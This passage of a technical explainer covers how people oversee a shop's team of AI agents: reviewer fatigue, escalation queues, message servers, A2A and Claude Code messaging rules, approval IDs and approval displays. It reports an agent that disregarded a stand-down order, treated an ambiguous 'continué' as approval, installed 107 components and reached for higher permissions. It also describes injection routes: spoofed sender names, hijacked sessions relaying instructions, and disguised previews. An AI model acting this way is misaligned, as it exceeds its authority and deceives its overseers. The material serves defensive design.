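People can't realistically read everything the agents write either. Hochstein reports that, at 250 words a minute, someone in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read a week of agent output, and someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Some employees have built tools to manage the load, including an agent that triages other agents' requests. But this also takes time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions employees spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

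NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that the study draws on internal data and 17 interviews. Wilmers and colleagues warn that many of the company's practices would not carry over to the rest of the economy. The shop's manager has far fewer agents but must also run the shop.

People who get too many requests also start to approve them by habit. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity called this a core vulnerability when they responded to a US government consultation.

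Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without prompts. Some accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

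If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of requests. After that, its chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests, the chance would be 60% at the 45th request.

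With that capacity, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. When every action was sent, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Both miss rates are high because the program that decided what to send was poor at judging these hard cases, and the reviewer was soon past capacity. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so the shop can't use the simulation to work out how many requests its manager can handle. But if fatigue works at all like this, answering the 40th request of the day takes two minutes and also makes the 41st answer less reliable. The price of shared attention counts only the delay, not the loss of reliability.

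Fatigue can be hard to notice from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before a failure gets through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time. Less disagreement might also mean the agent has improved, so the shop would need to check a sample of the approvals. The same paper recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, audits and canaries (planted test cases), because these still work when the reviewer's judgment has slipped.

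### Running the queue in the shop

The shop can reduce the number of questions by merging duplicates. If the refund agent and the supplier agent both need to know whether a kettle brand is being discontinued, the lead agent can ask the manager once and send the answer to both. Because the answer unblocks both tasks, the merged question should carry the sum of their delay weights. The manager still needs to approve each action separately, such as a $120 refund and a $180 refund, even if the lead agent shows the requests side by side.

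Questions that can wait should arrive together. Wang and colleagues assume one answer per period, but acknowledge that people often answer several questions in one session, in which case the questions should be ready when the session starts. Suppose the manager looks at the queue at 10:00 and 15:00, and an interruption in between loses the equivalent of ten minutes of work. At noon, the supplier agent has a question, and each hour without an answer loses the equivalent of two minutes. Waiting until 15:00 loses six minutes, which is less than the interruption would, so the lead agent should hold the question. If the checkout is down and each hour of waiting loses the equivalent of an hour's work, the lead agent should interrupt. Holding a question also gives the agent that raised it more time to find the answer itself.

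This only works if the lead agent can tell which questions are urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Each of the shop's agents sees only its own task, so it can't easily judge whether that task matters more than the others. It would be better for the agent to report the deadline, what happens if the deadline passes, and what other work it has. The lead agent can then assign one of a few urgency levels on a common scale. Only the top level should trigger a push notification to the manager.

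Each request should also state what the agent will do if nobody answers by a certain time. The supplier agent might write, "If I hear nothing by 17:00, I will reorder the usual quantity from our current supplier." If the manager is happy with that, they don't need to reply. The default should be an action the agent already has permission to take, and preferably one the shop can undo. When an agent asks for approval, the default has to be not to act. If the manager is away when the refund agent asks to pay $120, the agent doesn't issue the refund, but it can tell the customer that a decision is pending.

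Anthropic has built some of this into Claude Code's agent view, which is a research preview. The view groups sessions that need the user near the top, with a one-line version of each question, and can show how long a session has been waiting. It also sends a notification when a session starts to need input. The user can answer an ordinary question from the list, often by pressing the number of a suggested choice, but must open the session to answer a permission prompt. The shop could copy this distinction, since a quick reply is convenient for a fact but makes it easier to approve a payment without thinking.

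Sending the manager fewer requests probably reduces their load the most. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which rules first block forbidden actions, other rules then allow low-risk actions automatically, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. In the consultation that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites, Microsoft similarly argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The shop's lead agent can also answer questions that the manager has already settled.

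| What the subordinate agent wants | Who decides |
|---|---|
| To refund $30 | Nobody needs to, because the manager's grant covers it |
| To email a customer's full bank details | Nobody, because a rule forbids it |
| To know which return policy applies to an order | The lead agent, if the manager's notes settle it |
| To know whether to prefer a cheap supplier or a fast one | The manager the first time, then the lead agent in similar cases |
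| To refund $120 | The manager |

The lead agent is almost always available, so sharing it also causes less delay. If two blocked tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1, sharing adds a weighted delay of 1 when they wait for a lead agent who is available in every period, and 10 when they wait for a manager who is available in a tenth of them. Each routine question that the lead agent takes also leaves the manager with more attention for the $120 refund. The arrangement depends on the lead agent noticing when a request isn't routine, and a wrong answer from it can spread to all three subordinate agents.

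*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval can come from habit or fatigue, so it may be unsafe to let software move the line between these groups by learning from the manager's decisions. If the manager approves 40 refunds in a row between $50 and $60, for example, they may have stopped reading at the tenth. Rather than have software raise the refund agent's limit to $60 automatically, the shop can have the lead agent point out the pattern and ask whether to change the grant, with a few of the 40 cases attached for the manager to check.

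## Building the message server and its push notifications

The lead agent can sort only the questions that the message server delivers. The server is an ordinary program that needs no language model. Its builder has to decide who assigns sender names, how agents address messages, where the server stores waiting messages, how it delivers them and what it does when nobody answers.

### Names and addresses

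The server should add the sender's name to each message. If agents wrote their own names, a malicious email could lead the refund agent to sign as the operations manager. The shop can give each agent its own secret key. The program that runs the agent attaches the key to every message without showing it to the model, and the server looks up which agent the key belongs to. The key identifies the sender but doesn't show that the message is true.

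In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), the label inside a message isn't enough to tell a person from a lead agent. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a message's role field identifies the sender, but its only meaningful values are "user", for the side that assigns the task, and "agent", for the side that carries it out. A message to the refund agent would therefore have the role "user" whether it came from the lead agent or the manager. To tell them apart, the refund agent's side has to check the credentials that came with the message.

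The refund agent can address its message to "my principal", and the server looks up who that is. If the manager takes over from the lead agent for an afternoon, the shop changes one entry on the server. Because the server picks the recipient, the refund agent also can't choose a more lenient principal.

Names can clash if agents address each other directly. Claude Code lets a user's separate sessions send each other messages, as described in Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*. Claude can reach a session by name alone unless several running sessions share that name, in which case it adds a short identifier to the address. When someone starts a session under a name that another session on the machine is using, Claude Code normally gives the new session a variant of that name so that it doesn't receive the other session's messages.

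A request for information also needs a reply address. A Claude Code session can send a message to another machine without being connected to Remote Control, Anthropic's service for reaching sessions from elsewhere, but the message then has no reply address, so the receiving session can't answer it. This is acceptable for a notice, but a question needs an answer, so the shop's server should reject any request without a route for one.

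### Where messages wait

The server should write each request to a database before it tries to deliver it. If it kept requests only in memory, a restart would erase every open question, and the agents would keep waiting for answers.

A2A advises against relying on messages to deliver critical information. A receiver that loses its connection may miss updates, and agents don't have to keep every message in a task's history. It is safer to keep the question in a stored record and use the message only to announce it. The lead agent can then fetch the question even if it missed the announcement.

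An agent that receives no confirmation may send its request again. The server can recognise the copy if the agent gives each message its own identifier and reuses that identifier when it resends the message. A2A requires such an identifier but does not require agents to check for duplicates. Without the check, the manager could see two requests for the same $120 refund and approve both.

### Polling and push

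With polling, the receiver checks the server for new messages at intervals. If the shop grew to 20 agents and each checked every 30 seconds, they would make 2,400 checks an hour. If ten answers arrived in that hour, at least 2,390 checks would find nothing, and the average delay in picking up an answer would be 15 seconds. Checking every five minutes would reduce the total to 240 checks an hour but raise the average delay to two and a half minutes.

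A web server can easily handle 2,400 checks an hour, which is less than one a second. But if the language models did the checking, and each check made a model reread 10,000 tokens of its conversation, the 20 agents would process 24 million tokens an hour, almost all of them on checks that found no answer. An ordinary program can check instead and wake the model only when there is an answer. The documentation for Conductor, a program for running multi-step workflows, includes an example that polls a remote agent every five seconds.

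Push notifications make these checks unnecessary. The shop needs one sent to the lead agent or the manager's phone when a question arrives, and another sent to the refund agent when the answer arrives. The second is easy to overlook, but an agent that has ended its turn isn't running and can't check for the answer, which will stay on the server until something starts the agent again.

A2A supports polling and two ways for the server to send updates:

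| Method | How news reaches the receiver | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | The receiver checks at intervals | Infrequent updates, or a receiver behind a strict firewall | Delay and wasted checks |
| Streaming | The receiver opens a connection and the server sends updates over it | Watching a task live | The connection has to stay open |
| Push notification | The server contacts an address that the receiver supplied | Long tasks and receivers that disconnect | The server must be able to reach the receiver |

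Push notifications sometimes fail, so the shop should combine them with slow polling. If each of the 20 agents also checked the server every 15 minutes, that would add only 80 checks an hour, and a lost notification would delay an answer by at most 15 minutes.

### When nobody answers

The server should track the deadline in each request, because the agent may not be running when the deadline passes. At the deadline, the server closes the request and wakes the agent, which carries out the default action it stated in the request.

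*A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* recommends a time limit for each step, after which the system marks the task as failed or moves the question to another queue, where someone else can answer it. Without limits, old tasks pile up in storage and make it harder to see which ones are actually in progress.

### Claude Code's rules for incoming messages

Claude Code's cross-session messaging has rules for many of these problems. It connects one user's sessions so that, for example, a session that has settled a question can send the answer to another that is stuck on it.

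The receiving model reads messages between tool calls, so a message never interrupts a running tool. In the shop, an answer about the return policy would not cut off a payment halfway through. But if the code agent starts a 20-minute test, it won't read a message until the test ends. If the session is idle, Claude Code starts a new turn with the message.

Before delivery, the receiving session checks each message, with one of three outcomes. Claude Code delivers the message to the model, holds it until the user approves it or a change of settings lets it through, or refuses it and drops it. Users can choose one treatment for all incoming messages. If they don't, the outcome depends on whether the two sessions ask the user for permission before taking actions:

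| Receiving session | Sender says it skips permission prompts | Any other sender |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for permission | Held | Delivered |
| Skips permission prompts | Delivered | Held |

Holding messages for a session that skips prompts makes sense, because such a session could act on a harmful message before anyone noticed. But two sessions that skip prompts can message each other freely. If an attacker's instructions took over one session, it could pass those instructions to the other without a person seeing the message. The shop would need a separate check for agents that run this way.

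According to Anthropic, a delivered message never counts as the user's consent, so it can't answer a permission prompt. Claude Code treats any command in the message as plain text and doesn't attach files mentioned there. In earlier versions, a message that started a new turn could attach a file from the receiving machine, so the sender could choose what the receiver loaded. If the shop followed the same rules, the lead agent's message that "the $120 refund is approved" could not replace the manager's approval.

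Other rules limit how much can pile up:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Claude Code refuses a message of more than about a million characters to a session on the same machine | One huge message overwhelming the receiver |
| It refuses further messages after a rapid burst to one session | A runaway sender flooding the inbox |
| It limits repeated messages from one sender and drops identical copies that arrive close together | Two agents replying to each other endlessly |
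| It queues at most 50 accepted messages for the model to read | A backlog that the receiver can't work through |
| It holds at most 100 messages and drops the oldest beyond that | Unapproved messages piling up without limit |
| It drops a held message after five minutes by default | A message entering long after the situation has changed |

Agents can get into a loop by exchanging polite messages. If the lead agent thanks the refund agent for an update and the refund agent acknowledges the thanks, each message can start a new turn, which uses tokens and may produce another reply. Dropping identical messages stops the loop if both agents keep sending "Thanks!", but not if they vary the wording. The limit on repeated messages from one sender and the cap on the queue are meant to catch those loops.

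The five-minute deadline covers only the wait for the user to approve an incoming message, not the wait for an answer to a question. It would still work badly for the shop, because a manager who checks the queue at 10:00 and 15:00 would miss almost every held message. If a background session has no terminal attached, Claude Code keeps the approval dialog open and gives the user a full five minutes after returning. Users can also turn the deadline off, and it doesn't apply to messages held because the user chose to hold everything.

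Dropping the oldest held messages also has a weakness, because a flood of new ones can push out a real question. The shop could give each agent a separate limit and refuse new messages beyond it. A runaway agent would then block only its own messages.

Claude Code also reports back to the sender. If the sender is an interactive session on the same machine, Claude Code notifies it when the receiver holds its message and when the receiver later delivers it, denies it or lets it expire. After a refusal, Claude Code tells the sending model not to wait or resend. When Claude Code drops a message because of a limit, it names the limit and tells the model not to resend right away. After a burst, it suggests combining the remaining messages into one.

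Before version 2.1.236, Claude Code reported that messages in such a burst had been sent, although the receiving session had dropped them. In an escalation channel, such an error could leave an agent waiting for an answer to a question its principal never received.

A session can also request a single notice when another session on the same machine becomes idle or exits, so it doesn't have to keep checking. If no notice arrives within 12 hours, Claude Code cancels the request and notifies the requesting session.

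### How a task pauses in A2A

A2A is meant for agents from different companies that can't see each other's tools or memory. The shop might use A2A if it rented its supplier agent from an outside firm. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the first stable version came out in March 2026 and that more than 150 organizations support the protocol.

In A2A, the client is the side that hands out a task, and the server is the agent that carries it out. In the shop, the lead agent would be the client and the refund agent would be the server, and they could exchange messages without a separate message server.

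Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes two of the nine states a task can have as interrupted. One is "input-required", in which the refund agent's task would wait for an answer about the return policy. The lead agent would send that answer in a new message with the same task number.

"Auth-required" means the agent needs authorization, which may be a credential, such as an access token for another service, or a person's approval before a destructive action. If the lead agent can't grant the authorization, it can move its own task to auth-required and pass the request to whoever gave it that task. The request for the $120 refund could reach the manager this way.

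A2A recommends sending credentials over a secure channel directly to the agent that needs them. If they were passed back as ordinary messages, every agent along the chain could read them. But once the refund agent has its credential, it can resume without telling the lead agent, so the lead agent needs to follow the task's status to know that work has restarted.

Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that entering the auth-required state doesn't grant any permission. A credential obtained during one interruption also doesn't automatically cover later messages on the same task.

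By default, the call that hands out a task doesn't return until the task finishes or pauses. Ghumare suspects this default is the cause when agents' calls time out on long jobs. A lead agent that supervises three others should turn on the option that makes the call return immediately.

A2A doesn't let anyone restart a task that has completed, failed, been canceled or been rejected. If the refund agent marks its task as failed on Friday and the lead agent answers on Monday, A2A requires an error in reply. The lead agent then has to start a new task, which can refer back to the old one. A2A's *Life of a Task* defends this rule because it ties every result to one clearly defined piece of work. The rule also means that an agent shouldn't mark a task as failed just because an answer is slow.

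### Push notifications in A2A

A2A calls the web address that receives push notifications a webhook. For the question about the return policy, the exchange would work like this:

1. The lead agent hands the task to the refund agent and includes a webhook address, an authentication method and a secret for this task. It could also register these later.
2. The refund agent finds that neither version of the policy settles the case and moves the task to input-required.
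3. It sends a notification with the new state to the webhook and includes the secret.
4. The program at the webhook checks the secret, confirms that it recognises the task number and replies with a success code.
5. The lead agent reads the question and sends its answer to the refund agent under the same task number.

These push notifications go only from the agent doing the work to the one that assigned it. In step 5, the answer goes as an ordinary request to the refund agent's own address, so it can't arrive if the refund agent runs on a machine that accepts no incoming connections. A message server solves this by storing the answer until the refund agent connects.

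Both sides have to prove who they are. For ordinary requests, the lead agent checks the certificate of the refund agent's web address and sends credentials of a type the refund agent has said it accepts. The refund agent must check them on every request. For a notification, the refund agent presents the secret from step 1 and the lead agent's side checks it. Ghumare recommends a different secret for each registration, which limits the damage if one leaks.

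The sender of a notification should also check the webhook address. Otherwise, an attacker could register an address inside the sender's private network and cause the sender to make requests to machines that outsiders can't reach. A2A therefore recommends rejecting private addresses. If an organization runs all its agents on one private network, rejecting every private address would block its own notifications, so it should instead allow a short list of known addresses.

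A2A requires the sender to *attempt* delivery at least once. One passage in the specification recommends retrying after a failure, another only permits it, and the sender can give up after several failures in a row. A webhook that is down for an hour could therefore miss a question, so the slow polling is worth keeping as a backup. Retries can also deliver the same notification twice, so the receiver should ignore duplicates.

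Streaming is a poor substitute for push notifications during a long wait. The specification is inconsistent about whether a stream closes only when a task finishes or also when it pauses, so the stream may end just as the question arrives.

### Waiting for days without a running agent

Suppose the supplier agent asks the manager a question at 16:30 on Friday and gets an answer at 10:00 on Monday. If the agent kept running and checked for a reply every 30 seconds, it would check 7,860 times over those 65.5 hours. If its program restarted over the weekend, the agent might also lose its record of what it was waiting for.

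With durable waiting, the agent saves what it has finished, the open question and what it will do with the answer, then stops. When the answer arrives, the message server starts a new run of the agent and gives it the saved work and the answer. The agent uses no tokens while it waits, and a restart during that time doesn't lose the saved work.

AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use, takes this approach in its draft specification. An agent that needs outside input ends its run and reports what it is waiting for, and a later run receives the answer. Each open question has an identifier, which the answer must include. The draft also forbids agents from reporting the interrupted run as a success, because a dashboard would then show the task as finished while a customer was still waiting.

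Some tools keep a program running while they wait for a reply. When an A2A task needs input, AG2's *Advanced* has the client call a function that gets the reply, then continue the same turn. The example function waits for someone to type at a keyboard. This works well if the person is there, but it could easily fail if the wait lasts a weekend.

Tasks that wait for an answer need permanent storage, and so do their webhook registrations. Ghumare notes that A2A's programming tools keep tasks in memory by default, which is fine for a demonstration but loses them when the program restarts. If only the tasks survived a restart, the supplier agent would still have its question but not the address to which it should send the notification.

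The facts can change while the agent is stopped. By Monday, the supplier may have raised its price, or another employee may have placed the order. The agent should check the current state of the work before it acts on an answer that took days to arrive. The shop should also save the supplier agent's instructions with the task, or at least record which version the agent was using, in case someone edits them over the weekend.

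### The life of one request

The server can record each request's progress as one of six states. A request is *created* when the server has stored and numbered it. It becomes *delivered* when the principal's program confirms receipt, *seen* when the manager opens it or the lead agent's model reads it, and *answered* when the server has stored a reply. An unanswered request can also become *withdrawn*, if the agent finds the answer elsewhere or no longer needs it, or *expired*, if the deadline passes. Answered, withdrawn and expired are final states.

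| State | Failure it makes visible |
|---|---|
| Created | If the request stays here, the server can't reach the principal, perhaps because a webhook address is wrong or a machine is offline |
| Delivered | If it stays here, nobody has looked at it, perhaps because the manager has muted notifications or the lead agent is in the middle of a long tool call |
| Seen | If it stays here, the principal has read the question but can't or won't decide, perhaps because it is unclear |
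| Answered | If the agent's task is still paused, the answer hasn't got back to it |
| Withdrawn | If the manager had already seen the question, it took up attention for nothing |
| Expired | Nobody answered in time, and if this happens often, the manager has too many questions or the deadlines are too short |

A success code from a webhook proves only that a program received the notification, so the server shouldn't mark the notification as seen. The server should also record the answer's delivery separately, because otherwise a lost answer would look the same as one the agent had received and was acting on.

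Two changes can happen at almost the same moment, such as when the manager answers a question just as the supplier agent withdraws it. The server should accept whichever change reaches it first and tell the other side. If the manager answers at 17:01 and the question expired at 17:00, the server should tell them that the agent has been told to reorder from the current supplier, so they can cancel the order if they want something else. If the late reply approves a payment, the refund agent should ignore it, check that the refund is still due, and send a new request.

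## Presenting the question and matching the answer to it

Fast delivery is of little use if the principal can't tell what the agent is asking. Suppose the refund agent sends the lead agent this request:

> A customer is unhappy about a return. Is it OK to make an exception? Please reply as soon as possible.

The lead agent doesn't know which order this concerns, what the exception would be or when the answer is due. It has to write back, so the refund agent waits for a second reply. A simple "OK" would be worse, because nobody could work out afterwards what the lead agent had allowed.

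### What a request should contain

Here is a better version of the same request:

| Field | Filled in by | The refund agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Message server | 2087 |
| Sender | Message server | Refund agent |
| Task | Message server | Return of a kettle, order 4471, $42 |
| Question | Agent | The customer asked to return the kettle on 20 December, one day after the window closed. Should the shop accept it? |
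| Why the answer is needed | Agent | The return policy has no rule for late requests |
| What the agent has tried | Agent | Read the policy and looked up earlier late returns. Staff accepted some and refused others |
| Options | Agent | (a) Accept the return and refund $42, which the grant covers. (b) Refuse it. (c) Something else |
| Deadline | Agent | 17:00 on 22 December |
| If nobody answers | Agent | Tell the customer that a decision is pending, and pay nothing |
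| Outside sources read | Program that runs the agent | The customer's email of 20 December and the courier's tracking page |

The program that runs the agent should compile the last field from its log of what the agent opened. If the model writes the list itself, it may omit a source by mistake, or an email could instruct it to leave that email out.

Some of these fields are already standard. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of a standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs, requires a program to explain why it is asking the user something and requires the application to show which program is asking. Agent Client Protocol, which builds on the same rules, requires the display to identify the agent.

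The agent's reason for asking lets the reader notice when the question is the wrong one. If the supplier agent wants a delivery limit only to rule out a supplier the manager has already dropped, the manager can say so without looking up the limit. The list of what the agent has tried saves the reader from repeating a search and may show that the agent missed an obvious place to look.

Options make a reply quick, but they can leave out the best choice. With only (a) and (b), the manager might not think of store credit. Claude Code's tool for clarifying questions allows up to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and Anthropic suggests adding an "Other" choice for free text. If the user closes the question and types a general comment, the application can pass it on as a comment so that Claude doesn't treat it as one of the options. Helper agents that Claude starts can't use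 this tool, so if the shop's lead agent started its subordinates that way, they would need another channel for their questions.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval prompt include a field telling the user that the agent will pause if nobody answers. In version 2.1.200 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped question dialogs from continuing without an answer unless the user turns that behavior on.

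If the lead agent has to take the question to the manager, it should attach the original fields. Summarizing the refund agent's request would create another chance to lose the order number or present a customer's claim as fact.

### Tying the answer to its question

The manager may have several requests open on a phone, and a bare "yes" could belong to any of them. Claude Code has a documented solution in its channels, which are small programs that connect a session to something outside it, such as Telegram or Discord. A channel can relay permission prompts to the user's phone if the user opts in. Anthropic describes four steps:

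1. When a prompt opens in the terminal, Claude Code generates a short request ID and passes it to the channel with the details of the action.
2. The channel sends the prompt and the ID to the chat app.
3. The user replies with "yes" or "no" and the ID.
4. The channel converts this reply into a verdict. Claude Code acts on the verdict only when its ID belongs to a prompt that is still open.

The ID is five random letters and never contains an "l", which looks like a "1" or a capital "I" on a phone. Suppose the manager has two prompts open, one to refund $120 (ID "kqwmt") and one to delete an old table of order records (ID "bxrfa"). Replying "Yes kqwmt" approves the refund and leaves the deletion pending.

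The same prompt stays open in the terminal while Claude Code waits for a reply from the phone. It applies whichever answer arrives first and closes the other prompt, so a second answer can't reverse the first or trigger the action again.

Each ID has five letters drawn from a set of 25, so there are 25⁵, or 9,765,625, possible IDs. In a session with 100 prompts, the chance that any two share an ID is about 0.05%, and with 1,000 prompts it is about 5%. If two prompts share an ID, a late reply to one could approve the other. So once an ID has repeated, Claude Code drops every channel reply that carries it, and the user has to answer in the terminal.

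The shop's server could avoid repeats by numbering requests in order, but then a manager who typed 2078 instead of 2087 might answer a different open request. With random letters, a typing error will almost always match no open request.

The channel passes a reply without an ID to Claude as an ordinary chat message, not a verdict, and the prompt stays open. If the ID is wrong, Claude Code silently drops the reply. Neither mistake can approve the wrong action, but the manager may put the phone away believing that the customer will get the money. When the ID is wrong, the shop's server should reply that no open request has that ID.

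An ID also can't help if the program attaches old input to a new prompt. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.234 Major Updates* (2026) reports a bug in which Claude Code could take earlier input as the answer to a new prompt if the user closed a tab showing file changes while Claude Code was asking for confirmation again. A similar problem arises if the agent changes the action after the manager has opened the request. The server should store the order, amount and recipient with the ID. If the refund agent changes $120 to $180, the server should close the request and open a new one with a new ID.

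Other systems match answers to questions differently. In Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a program that needs several things names each one and adds a token, which comes back with the answers. Claude Code's tool for clarifying questions stores each answer under the question's wording. That could fail if the refund agent asked "Should the shop accept this return?" about two orders at once, so separate identifiers are safer.

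The reply also needs more than two possible values. In the Model Context Protocol, a user can accept a request, decline it, or cancel it by closing the window without choosing. The refund agent can tell the customer if the manager declines the late return, but it should ask the manager again later if the manager closed the question without choosing.

### Checking the person who replied

In a group chat, everyone can read the request ID. The ID links a reply to a prompt, but it doesn't show that the person who replied was allowed to answer.

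Chat apps give accounts and rooms separate identifiers. Anthropic tells builders to check the account's identifier against a list of permitted senders before the channel forwards anything. If the shop's channel checked only the room's identifier, and the manager used a group chat with the warehouse staff, anyone in the group could approve the $120 refund by typing "yes kqwmt", including a courier added for one delivery. They could also send the agent other messages, which it might follow as instructions.

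The Telegram and Discord channels use pairing to add accounts to their lists of allowed senders. The user sends the channel's bot a private message, receives a code, and approves the code in their own Claude Code session. This shows that the same person controls the chat account and the session. Anthropic advises against turning on the relay in a channel that doesn't authenticate senders, because anyone who can reply there can approve the agent's actions.

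### When the display misleads

An approval screen often shows text that came from a customer, a supplier or a web page. Anyone who controls that text can try to make a harmful action look harmless.

Some characters are invisible, and others, which are needed in documents that mix English and Arabic, change the direction in which the text after them appears. Both kinds can make the text on the screen differ from the text the computer acts on. For example, the digits of an account number could appear in a different order from the one the payment system receives. Look-alike quotation marks can similarly mislead a reader by making a piece of text seem to end early.

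Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (2026) reports that look-alike characters could disguise the previews Claude Code relayed to chat apps. Since that version, Claude Code has neutralized these characters, along with invisible and direction-changing ones, and reduced each run of spaces to one. A separate fix for the terminal stops tabs or invisible characters from hiding part of a command in the approval dialog, according to Anthropic's August release notes (2026). The shop should clean the text on every screen where the manager can approve something.

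Older versions of Claude Code cut the relayed preview of an action to about 200 characters, so if a payment command named the recipient last, the phone might not show it. Newer versions relay up to 3,500 characters in full. For longer text, they show the start and the end, with a count of the characters left out of the middle, so the shop could require the manager to open the full text before approving anything that long.

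Permission prompts can also contain passwords or access keys, which would pass through a chat app. Claude Code replaces recognizable keys with a "redacted" marker. It never masks text that contains parts of a command, file path or web address, so that the marker doesn't hide what the user is approving. It also misses secrets that have no recognizable beginning or that contain spaces or line breaks, such as a private key file. Anthropic tells builders to treat the relayed text as untrusted unless they control which versions of Claude Code send it, because older versions have none of these protections.

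### Summaries written by the agent under review

None of this cleaning can correct an inaccurate description. Anthropic notes that Claude usually writes the summary shown in the prompt for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The agent asking to act therefore also describes the action to the person who has to judge it.

Even an accurate description of one action can leave out what makes it wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent had earlier copied raw invoice rows into the file.

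The researchers had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve actions like this one. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rules.

| What the display showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
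| Also the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action from a trusted record, and stated what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. Organizing the facts this way may have reduced unsafe approvals, but the result is inconclusive. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points lower than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Adding the facts made a larger difference than organizing them, but people took more than twice as long as with the short description and refused slightly more legitimate actions. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the last two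 displays.

For the $120 refund, the server should build the main line of the prompt from the payment the agent has prepared. The line could read "Pay $120 to the card used for the espresso machine order". The agent's reasons can go below, labelled as the agent's.

Anthropic goes further in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, because the agent could talk it into a bad decision. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. A manager can check such details, so the shop has less reason to hide the agent's explanation from them.

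A better display helps only if the manager reads it. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This is probably partly because most single commands are harmless, but a plan may also be easier to judge because it shows what the steps are for.

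### Answers that turn into approvals

Suppose the refund agent asks, "Nine customers from the December sale are waiting for refunds. Should I take care of them?" and the manager replies, "Yes, go ahead." The manager may want the agent to find out which refunds are due. The agent may take the reply as approval to pay all nine, including three over $50. The meaning of "yes" depends on the question, so a vaguer question lets the agent read more into the reply.

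*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real case at a university lab. The lead researcher had decided against installing a piece of software, and an oversight agent had told the lab's main agent to stand down. Six hours later, the researcher shared an article about the software and asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the software as the solution to a problem, and the researcher replied "continué", usually meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the software "with your approval" and began without waiting for a reply.

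The agent installed 107 components and overwrote the system's list of existing skills. When later steps failed, it tried commands that needed higher permissions, until the researcher noticed after about twelve minutes and stopped it. The agent also had conflicting instructions and unrestricted access to the command line, so the ambiguous word wasn't the only cause. But a system that required explicit approval for the installation would not have accepted "continué".

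Models that review approvals make similar mistakes. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. Under its instructions, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

The shop can reduce this risk by giving answers and approvals different forms. An answer selects an option or supplies a fact. An approval applies to one stored action, with its order, amount and recipient, and the manager gives it with a separate button or a reply that carries the ID. The two can appear on the same screen. In Claude Code's relay, a "yes" allows only one action. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) criticizes systems that grant consent for a whole tool. Under such a system, a shop manager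 who approved one email would also have approved every later one. A manager who wants to give standing permission should change the agent's grant.

When the manager agrees to only part of a request, they should explicitly refuse the rest. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives this rule to the simulated user in its tests, so that agreement to one part never implies consent to another. For the nine refunds, the manager could write, "Pay the six that are within your limit. Don't pay the other three until I have approved each one."

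Stating the limits of what an agent may do seems to help it stay within them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when its instructions stated what it was authorized to do, and in 17.1% when they did not. The test concerned the original instructions, so the effect could be smaller when the limits are stated in a reply.

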